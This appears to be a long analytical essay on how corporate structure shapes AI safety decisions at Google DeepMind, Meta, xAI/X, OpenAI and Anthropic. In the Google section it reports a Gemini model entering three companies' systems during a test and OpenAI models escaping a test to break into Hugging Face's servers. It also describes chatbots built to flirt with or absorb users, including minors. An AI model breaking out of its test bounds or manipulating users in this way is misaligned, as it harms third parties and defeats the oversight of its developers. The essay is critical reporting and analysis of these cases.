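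Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that they "must operate with absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Since 2025 he had also been Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. So the executive who can hold a model back for more tests is now also responsible for getting it into Google's products. Even a cautious person in the job would face this conflict, because they would have to explain a delay to colleagues waiting for the model.

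Hassabis had partly resisted commercial pressure. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, adds that Hassabis demanded and won more control after Gemini's failure with pictures of people in 2024. Google and Hassabis both say he chose to step back because he prefers science to management.

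The change was less abrupt than it looked. Five of Reuters' sources said that Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier. If they are right, he already had that role when Google published Gemini 3's safety report on time, which is some evidence that his promotion won't make releases sloppier. But Hassabis was still chief executive then, and Google was about to take the lead.

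Decision-making at the lab has also changed location. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Hassabis works in London. Insider.gr's *Google* relays a Financial Times report that Google wants to turn London's scientific research culture into a business built on AI products, and that Brin's influence has grown. Google's spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

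Several senior people left. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical co-leads, left to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, who also left. Google is investing in the company, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

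There is little evidence that these exits were a protest over safety or the Pentagon contract. Employees told Nolan that people left because rivals offered a lot of money, shares in a lab about to go public might make them rich, and they were frustrated at being behind. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by a safety researcher who did resign over the Pentagon contract, acknowledges that no public information ties Dean's departure to the contract.

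The departures may still matter for safety. Three of Reuters' sources said that staff under some of these leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their projects.

### The contest for Google's chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and doesn't have enough of them. DeepMind needs them to train and test models, Google Cloud rents them to customers, and Search and the Gemini app need them to answer users. While DeepMind is using a chip for an experiment, Google Cloud can't rent it out.

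One of Reuters' sources said that this had caused tension between DeepMind and the cloud division, whose leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease it. Another source said he had been the main contact between the two even before he moved to California. There is therefore very little evidence for the contest, but the shortage behind it is public. Pichai told investors in July that Google would keep building infrastructure to relieve it.

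It isn't clear that the cloud division has gained anything from the reorganisation. Its leaders may expect Kavukcuoglu to give them more chips, or only to settle arguments faster. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, so they can put a price on every chip the lab asks for. DeepMind's researchers would find it much harder to put a price on an experiment, especially a safety test that finds no problems.

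Safety tests use chips that a firm could rent out instead. This may give it a reason to skip the tests, but the direct cost is probably small. Suppose eight weeks of tests occupy 5,000 chips day and night, and each chip would otherwise earn $2 an hour (all invented figures). The tests then cost about $13m in lost rent. In the earlier example, eight weeks of delay cost the firm $160m, and it waited only if it bore at least 32% of the loss from a failure. Adding the lost rent raises that threshold to 35%.

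A shortage does more damage if it slows the tests. If the testers get a third fewer chips and are limited by computing, the same tests take 12 weeks. The delay then costs $240m, and with the rent included the firm waits only if it bears at least 51% of the loss. A lab could therefore cut its testing just because the testers were the last to get chips, without anyone deciding that safety mattered less.

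So far, the sources describe the computing shortage only as a cause of slow and weak models. Independent labs must also divide their computing power between research and customers. Google's ownership gives DeepMind access to far more chips than it could have bought alone, but DeepMind must share them with Google's cloud division and several very large products.

### The responsibility team

The change most directly concerned with safety came in early September, when Google moved DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal saw the internal email announcing the move. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item, summarises the Journal's report.

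The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Some safety research stayed in DeepMind. Several team members asked to transfer to research groups there, but Google turned some of them down.

The team now belongs to an organisation led by Kent Walker, who defended the Pentagon contract to staff. Before the move, it was part of the lab whose models it tests. Its head, Helen King, co-chaired the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. If she still does, someone who reviews DeepMind's projects now reports to the department responsible for Google's relations with governments.

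Staff told their managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a further concern that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

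Google's reorganisation has some merit. In early 2024 the company had split up Jen Gennai's responsible innovation group, whose reviewers had advised against launching Bard. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, about 90% of the group's roughly 30 members went to the trust and safety team, which was already in global affairs. The new arrangement therefore puts people who test models in the same organisation as people who deal with the abuse of products. It also means that Kavukcuoglu no longer manages the people who test his models, so they can be more honest about what they find.

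But in April 2024 Google had argued the opposite when it moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). The staff feared losing this closeness in 2026. Google may have learned in the meantime that closeness mattered less than it had thought, but has not said so.

Global affairs is also an odd place to put independent testers, though the danger is greater to frank testing and disclosure than to the timing of releases. Global affairs doesn't earn money from launches, so its managers have less reason than a product team to hurry. But their job is to protect Google's standing with lawmakers and the public, which gives them more reason to care about failures that people would blame on Google than to look for harm that nobody would trace back to it. They also have an interest in how test results look. A finding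 that Gemini makes lonely users more dependent on it would help a safety team but hinder a lobbyist arguing against a law on chatbots.

King has given assurances on access, computing power and headcount, all of which matter to the testers' work. Testers need access to unfinished models and to the engineers who built them, because a fault found a week before launch is hard to fix. They also need chips, and now have to compete for them from outside the lab. The next round of cuts could shrink the team from 90 people to 60 without any announcement. The weakness of these assurances is that Google can overrule King, as it could overrule DeepMind on its promise about patient data. King doesn't control the Gemini teams or allocate Google's chips.

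To check whether the assurances have held, one would compare two figures from before and after September: how long before launch the team first received each model, and how many recommendations Google overruled. Google could publish those figures without revealing anything dangerous. Until it does, outsiders depend largely on staff, whose contracts have discouraged them from saying much.

### The test in May

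Also in September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

The seriousness of that delay depends on when Google found out about the intrusion. If it knew in May, it kept quiet while it promoted its next flagship model and reorganised the lab. A company may need a few weeks to repair the damage and warn those affected before it tells the public, but three months is a long time. If Google discovered the intrusion only much later, the slow disclosure is easier to excuse, but the late discovery suggests that Google monitored its tests poorly.

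The usual complaint about early release doesn't apply to such incidents. The release inequality assumes that a model does no harm while the company waits and tests it, but here the testing caused the harm. More weeks of testing would not have helped unless Google had also isolated the tests better. Google's rivals have the same problem. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI has no parent company, so such failures can happen without one, though hurry may make any lab more likely to set up its tests badly.

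### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. He wrote that releasing its abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also gave the American government early access and said that it would collect testers' feedback before making the model widely available. Kanchwala reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access next. Google set no date for a general launch.

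Argon is restricted because it is good at finding and fixing flaws in software, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Early testers used it to find a flaw that exposed personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Google says that Argon refuses to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that the company monitors the model's reasoning for signs that the model is going beyond what the user wanted.

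Google's decision to withhold its best model from nearly all its customers is the strongest evidence against the view that it simply rushes releases. It did so after ten months without a clear lead and while its co-founder was demanding speed. By contrast, it had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users within days of release.

However, several other things made it easier for Google to be cautious this time. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in the same way, so Google wasn't giving up a market that its rival was serving without restrictions. In June the American government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to models it had already released, which showed that a wide launch could end in an embarrassing withdrawal. Pichai had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord the day before the announcement. A model with few users also needs few chips, although it is only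 a guess that this influenced Google.

A restricted launch also let Google announce a flagship sooner than it could have offered one to everyone. According to 凤凰网, SemiAnalysis had predicted in August that Google might publicise Gemini 4 early to fill the gap left by Gemini 3.5 Pro. FutureSearch's forecast *Gemini 4 general availability date* dates the start of the model's pre-training (the first main stage of training) to 21 July. If that applies to Argon, Google gave the model to outsiders 71 days after starting to train it, and many of the safety tests must have taken place while the responsibility team was changing departments. However, the date is second-hand and may only be the day the training became public knowledge. The forecast's middle estimate for general release was mid-June 2027.

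Google published more about its precautions on 13 October in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). But Argon came too soon after the September move to show whether the team's new position has weakened its work, because much of the preparation would have begun under the old arrangement.

Access for a few security experts brings Google little revenue, so the restriction has not yet cost it much. Caution will cost Google more when Argon, or a similar model, is ready for Search and for cloud customers who could switch to a competitor. Kavukcuoglu will then have to weigh further testing against the need to supply models for Google's products, which is also his responsibility.

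## Chatbots and image tools inside social networks: Meta and X

In early 2024 Meta released companion chatbots for use inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image editor to X, the social network it owned. Both companies could offer new AI features to millions of existing users, including children, who did not need to install anything. In these cases the limits on what the AI would do mattered more than the release date, and at each company one man could overrule everyone who wanted stricter limits.

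### What a conversation is worth to an advertising company

Between July and September 2026, Meta's apps brought in about 19 cents per daily user per day. If a typical user spends an hour a day in the apps (an invented figure), each minute is worth about a third of a cent. A chatbot without advertisements costs Meta money at first, because a minute of chat may replace a minute of scrolling past advertisements. It pays for itself if it brings people back to the app more often, or if Meta learns enough from the conversations to charge more for its other advertisements. If chatting takes up two of the 60 minutes, and what Meta learns makes the other 58 worth 5% more, Meta gains about 0.3 cents per user per day, or roughly $1bn a year from a billion users.

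Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them. Someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Even with these exceptions, Meta gains more when people confide in its chatbot than when they ask it for the weather.

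Such a company can manipulate users without anyone there planning to. Engineers can try two versions of a chatbot on random groups of users and keep the one that people talk to for longer. If that version flatters lonely people or flirts with them, the company may profit from this before anyone there notices.

A limit on this behaviour that makes a chatbot less absorbing lowers revenue for as long as the limit stays in place, whereas a launch delay ends. A limit that cost $1m a week would take about three years to cost as much as the eight-week delay in the invented example of the release decision. A company under no pressure to launch early can therefore still have a lasting reason to launch with weak safeguards.

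### The rules Meta wrote for its chatbots

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The 200-odd-page document set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One reply listed as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The document banned replies describing a child as sexually desirable, but the rule Horwitz quotes applied only to children under 13.

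The guidelines also permitted responses that had nothing to do with children. A chatbot could invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the story was untrue. It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Rules this broad suggest that the company was reluctant to refuse requests of any kind, more than that it had a plan to keep children talking. An Online Journalism Awards entry summarising Horwitz's reporting likewise says the guidelines stressed giving users what they want. However, giving users what they want and keeping children talking are hard to separate in a business that depends on attention.

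Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules in the document, as did its chief ethicist, so giving reviewers a stronger right to object would not have helped. At Google, by contrast, reviewers advised against launching Bard, and their manager allegedly removed the advice.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent and said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company declined to share the new version.

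The people who approved the 200-page document may never have read that example, but in that case the review failed on the subject where a mistake was least excusable. Meta also had plenty of warning that people were worried about its chatbots. A letter from Senator Edward Markey's office after the Reuters report mentions that Markey had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in September 2023. The letter cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI companions, though not only Meta's.

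The standards show what Meta was prepared to accept, but not what its chatbots usually did. An earlier Wall Street Journal investigation found in April 2025 that the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages and that some of the chatbots' characters were themselves under age.

### Parental controls and the "Mark decision"

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram, and obtained emails and messages in which employees discussed the company's chatbots. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a January 2026 Reuters report reproduced by LexisNexis, describes these emails and messages.

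In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. He didn't think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. According to a message from February, Zuckerberg also thought it should be blocked, and he wanted to keep sexually explicit conversations away from at least the younger teenagers.

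On other points he wanted fewer limits than his staff did. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", on general principles of "choice and non-censorship", and that adults should be able to have racier conversations. In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots open to under-18s. One of the two employees had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but the AI group's managers had refused, "stating Mark decision".

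The documents Reuters saw contain nothing written by Zuckerberg, so they give only other people's accounts of what he wanted. The state also chose which messages to file. Stone accused it of "cherry-picking" and pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and under-age romantic characters for adults. That is a fair answer to the worst reading of the case, but it doesn't address the parental controls, which would have let families decide about their own children without changing the chatbots for adults.

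Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, and he predicted a backlash. His objection was partly commercial, since he expected Meta to bear more of the harm from a failure than Zuckerberg apparently expected.

None of the messages Reuters quotes mentions advertising revenue or a competitor's launch. The recorded reason for Zuckerberg's position was a principle about free choice. That principle would be convenient for a company that earns money from attention, but the documents do not show that money was his reason.

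### Teenagers lose access

In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version. This came two years after Sinha's objection and about five months after the Reuters article on the standards. It also came within days of the court papers becoming public and weeks before the scheduled trial, so Meta's lawyers may have influenced the decision as much as its safety staff did.

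In April, Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico had asked the court to appoint a Child Safety Monitor, whom Meta would pay for at least five years. The monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish regular findings. Meta replied that focusing on a single platform was misguided when teenagers use hundreds of other apps. It also argued that the state's demands would "infringe on parental rights", although its own employees had written that it refused to give parents an off switch.

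Meta's August 2026 settlement with the attorneys general concerned social media, so it leaves open what the law requires of a chatbot. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Horwitz that a platform that lets a user post troubling material differs from one that produces the material itself. She thought the difference was morally clear, but said of the law that "we don't have the answers yet". Until courts provide them, a company can't easily estimate what a harmful chatbot will cost it.

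Regulators have also started to question Meta's launch decisions. On 6 October 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. Instants is not a chatbot, but the investigation raises the same concern about releasing products before assessing their risks.

### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". It is unclear which product he meant, because Muse names a family of models. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it an advanced model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal agent, software that carries out tasks for its user.

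If his account is right, Meta accepted months of delay even though it was not leading the AI race, which would be strong evidence against the view that an advertising company always releases AI as soon as it can. But the account is his alone, and he didn't say what Meta had found, which tests it ran or when the product would otherwise have come out. He was also responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called three days earlier for the industry to slow down, and the delay supported his own argument that companies didn't need to coordinate. Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, which every report attributed to weak performance, shows that companies also delay models for reasons other than safety.

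His argument is worth considering whatever the reason for the delay. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post, which gives two reasons for labs to be careful without being told to. "Labs face significant liability if their models cause harm", he wrote, and people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask.

His point about liability is that k, the firm's share of the loss in the release inequality, is already high. Meta had announced its settlement with the attorneys general the month before, so he had reason to believe it. His point about users seems right for an agent, because someone whose agent leaks their passwords or books the wrong flight will notice and stop using it.

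Zuckerberg's argument works badly for companion chatbots. A lonely 14-year-old who wants a chatbot to say it loves them gets what they asked for and comes back the next day. The chatbot does what its user wants and its owner profits, so neither has a reason to complain. The argument therefore explains both why Meta might delay Muse for security and why it could leave its companions open to teenagers for two years.

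### How the image editor reached X

Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded xAI in 2023. By the time of the scandal, xAI owned X, whereas at Google the company with the existing products owns the AI lab. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X. A user could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result where anyone, including the person in the photograph, could see it.

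*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, covers the months before the editor's launch through accounts from former employees of both companies. After Musk returned from his government job in May 2025, he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people spend talking to Grok. xAI released a flirtatious companion called Ani, instructed to be jealous, expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and keep the conversation going. The company had previously told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer it had dropped this rule for some of them.

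One worker on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. These teams found it hard even to work out whom to contact at xAI. X mostly found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, a method that cannot recognise a picture Grok made a second ago. For most of 2025 xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members, against dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. (xAI had also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report.)

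Much of this account comes from anonymous sources who had left, some unhappily, and neither xAI nor X answered the reporters' questions. But the Post had copies of Ani's instructions, and the public results were consistent with the other claims. In December xAI merged its editing tools into X and made them available to anyone with an account.

### Three million images

Use of the editor rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users had asked Grok to put real women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and some had asked it to do the same to children.

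The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI model, the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which suggests a total of about 3 million. The group identified 101 as sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in 11 days.

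The sample is large enough to make the 65% precise to within a percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The way the group classified the images matters more than either margin of error. It counted any person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it could judge ages only by appearance. It also couldn't tell whether the person had consented, so Musk's bikini picture would count. Three million is therefore too high as an estimate of pictures made without consent, though nobody knows by how much.

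Other counts broadly agree. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

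All these researchers could count only what Grok posted in public. Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, reports from a stock market filing that xAI's models generated 10 billion images a month in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the public pictures were only about one in 800 of all those generated, even at the January peak. Nobody outside the company has measured what the rest contained, although two former employees claimed that more than half of Grok's traffic involved sexual material.

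Bard and the Bing chatbot caused little documented harm outside testers' reports and journalists' experiments. In X's case, the victims were real people who saw the images of themselves and publicly asked Grok or X to remove them, and the damage was obvious within days. X was also slow to remove the images. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH sample were still on X on 15 January.

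### Payment before prohibition

X restricted the tool in stages. The dates and gaps below come from Conger and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues, Ofcom, and the Newswav and Futurism chronologies.

| Date | What changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering real photographs | Undress people in public, free of charge |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image tool to paying users | Pay and carry on, or use Grok's website for nothing |
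| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing | Request leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, or bikinis in the Grok app in the United States |
| By October | In Britain, xAI blocks pornographic images in the separate Grok service and explicit talk by companions such as Ani | Use these features outside Britain |

The limit to paying users did some good, since the number of images fell sharply. It may also have made abusers easier to identify, because payments can usually be traced to a name. But paying users could still make exactly the kind of images people were complaining about, and critics said X was now charging for abuse. The limit may not have worked as announced either, since The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and undress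 people.

X took 16 days to stop its chatbot from publicly posting images that digitally undressed strangers, and it charged for the edits in the meantime. It could have switched off edits of real people until it had fixed the tool, as Google did with Gemini's images of people in 2024.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This doesn't contradict the CCDH, which counted sexualised images and not only naked ones. He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that when someone finds a way to trick it, "we fix the bug immediately". But the typical user got a bikini image just by asking, without tricking Grok, and a worker on the image generator had often come across requests to undress people since the spring, so the problem wasn't fixed immediately. Musk responded to the British investigation by saying that the government wanted an excuse for censorship.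 X claimed "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

### Eleven months without a decision

British and European law both required X to consider the risks before launching such a feature. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before making a significant change. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened a case two weeks later. *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (Nairametrics, 2026) quotes the duty to send the Commission a risk report before deploying any function with a "critical impact" on the platform's risks.

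Neither has ruled on whether X broke the law. In October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not yet issued a provisional view. It had dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography because X had closed the gaps Ofcom found. Ofcom couldn't investigate images made in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. However, xAI restricted that service after Ofcom contacted it.

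The European case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the risk rules had failed before the editor was launched. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". A company that decides which of its services to assess can leave out the dangerous one. In the same week, a European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if nobody enforces the existing ones.

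French prosecutors have been more aggressive. In March they told the American authorities they suspected Musk had encouraged the controversy to "artificially" increase the value of his company (CP24, 2026, *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*). They summoned him for a voluntary interview in April (Fortune, 2026), and by May they had opened a criminal investigation that covers the images and other matters (Davies, 2026, *French prosecutors reportedly escalate probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk*).

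The scandal coincided with a surge in interest in Grok, though nobody has proved that Musk wanted a scandal. Worldwide downloads of the Grok app between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same days of December, and the app climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT into Apple's top 10. X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history that week, without mentioning the images. A firm has little financial reason to test first if it gains users from a failure within days and regulators haven't decided on a penalty eleven months later.

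### Founder or business model

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Musk controlled xAI when it owned X, and he controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026. No board or group of shareholders could have forced either man to listen to his safety staff. But the two companies earn money differently, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the advertising model matters.

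Although X sells advertising, that explains rather little of what happened there. Few brands want to appear beside a picture of an undressed stranger, so a manager who cared only about advertisers would have pulled the tool in the first week. xAI was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and needed to show that people used Grok. X supplied the audience and the photographs, but xAI could have had the same motive without owning a social network. Its measure of use, "user active seconds", would have suited a chatbot funded by subscriptions just as well.

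Musk's own role is clearer. He promoted time spent as a measure, posted the bikini picture that set off the surge, and boasted about Grok's rise in the app charts during the outcry. Ashley St. Clair, a writer targeted by Grok's users, said he could have stopped the abuse alone. She is not a neutral witness, because she is in a custody dispute with him, but nobody at X seems to have had the authority to stop it without him.

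The business model explains more at Meta, where it gives the company a reason to build companions and to want long, personal conversations. But the staff who pushed for parental controls worked for the same advertising business as Zuckerberg, and so did Clegg, who thought the company's approach to sexualised companions unwise. Advertising revenue therefore didn't dictate the decision. An ordinary chief executive who had rejected parental controls that his own staff wanted might have worried about the board's reaction when this became public.

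Founders are not always reckless. Page and Brin control Google through their shares, and Google held LaMDA back for a year and a half. If Zuckerberg's account of Muse is accurate, he went from loosening limits in 2024 to accepting a delay of several months in 2026, with the same votes and the same source of income. A founder who can't be dismissed can disappoint investors for the sake of safety, which a hired manager might not dare to do. Control by one person seems to make a company's caution less predictable, because it depends on that person's beliefs and reaction to criticism.

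This comparison can't clearly separate the effect of founder control from that of advertising, because Google, Meta and X all have controlling founders and all sell advertising. Microsoft has no such founder, but it also sells mainly to businesses, and those customers are enough to explain its retreat over Recall. A better test would be a large social network that depends on advertising and whose board can dismiss the chief executive. Without one, it seems likely that founder control mattered more than the revenue model at X. At Meta, the revenue model probably made companions attractive, while Zuckerberg's control probably determined how few safeguards they had. The monitor New Mexico asked for would have changed that control by giving employees someone to report to whom Zuckerberg couldn't fire, but it wouldn't have changed the revenue model.

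## OpenAI and Anthropic: labs without a parent company

OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious labs to compare with Google DeepMind, because they face the same competition but don't belong to a search or cloud company. The comparison is imperfect because both rent computing power from cloud companies that own shares in them, and both had founders who worried about the dangers of AI.

### Who can stop a release

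OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. At the restructuring the foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and later funding rounds will have diluted both. The foundation controls the company through a special right to appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety matters the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which in theory sets k in the release inequality at 100%.

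Google never gave DeepMind's founders anything like this. But when OpenAI restructured, the boards of the foundation and the company had nearly the same members, so directors who used the foundation to overrule the company would mostly have been overruling themselves.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its equivalent of the foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

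Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), and they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who agreed. A Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can block some important decisions, on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed by late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the company's charter, says the company must also warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

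For part of 2026, the trust's directors were not a majority of the board. The trust picks four of the seven directors, but one of the four resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties, so a release could have gone ahead even if all three of the trust's directors opposed it. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat, so the fault lies more with them than with the charter.

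Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the first stock market listing by a frontier AI lab. OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. With the listing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders came to hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although the founders own only about a tenth of the business. The first of the filing's seven drafts had no such share, according to a comparison in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

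The founders' share protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, who can't outvote it, but it may also weaken the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focused on this clause. Mowshowitz (2026) read the new filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

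| Body | What it can stop | Limits on its power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Anything, by replacing the company's directors | Its board overlaps with the company's |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model | The foundation's board chooses its members |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anything the board can stop, by replacing most of the directors | Founders and employees can overrule it together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
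| Anthropic's founders | Most proposals that need a shareholder vote | Their share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes. That makes Anthropic less dependent on one person's judgement than Meta or xAI. The trustees include a former head of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert, a physicist and the head of a health charity. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, though trustees without safety expertise may do better than experts who trust their own opinions, if they know when to ask for advice.

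### What takes the place of a parent

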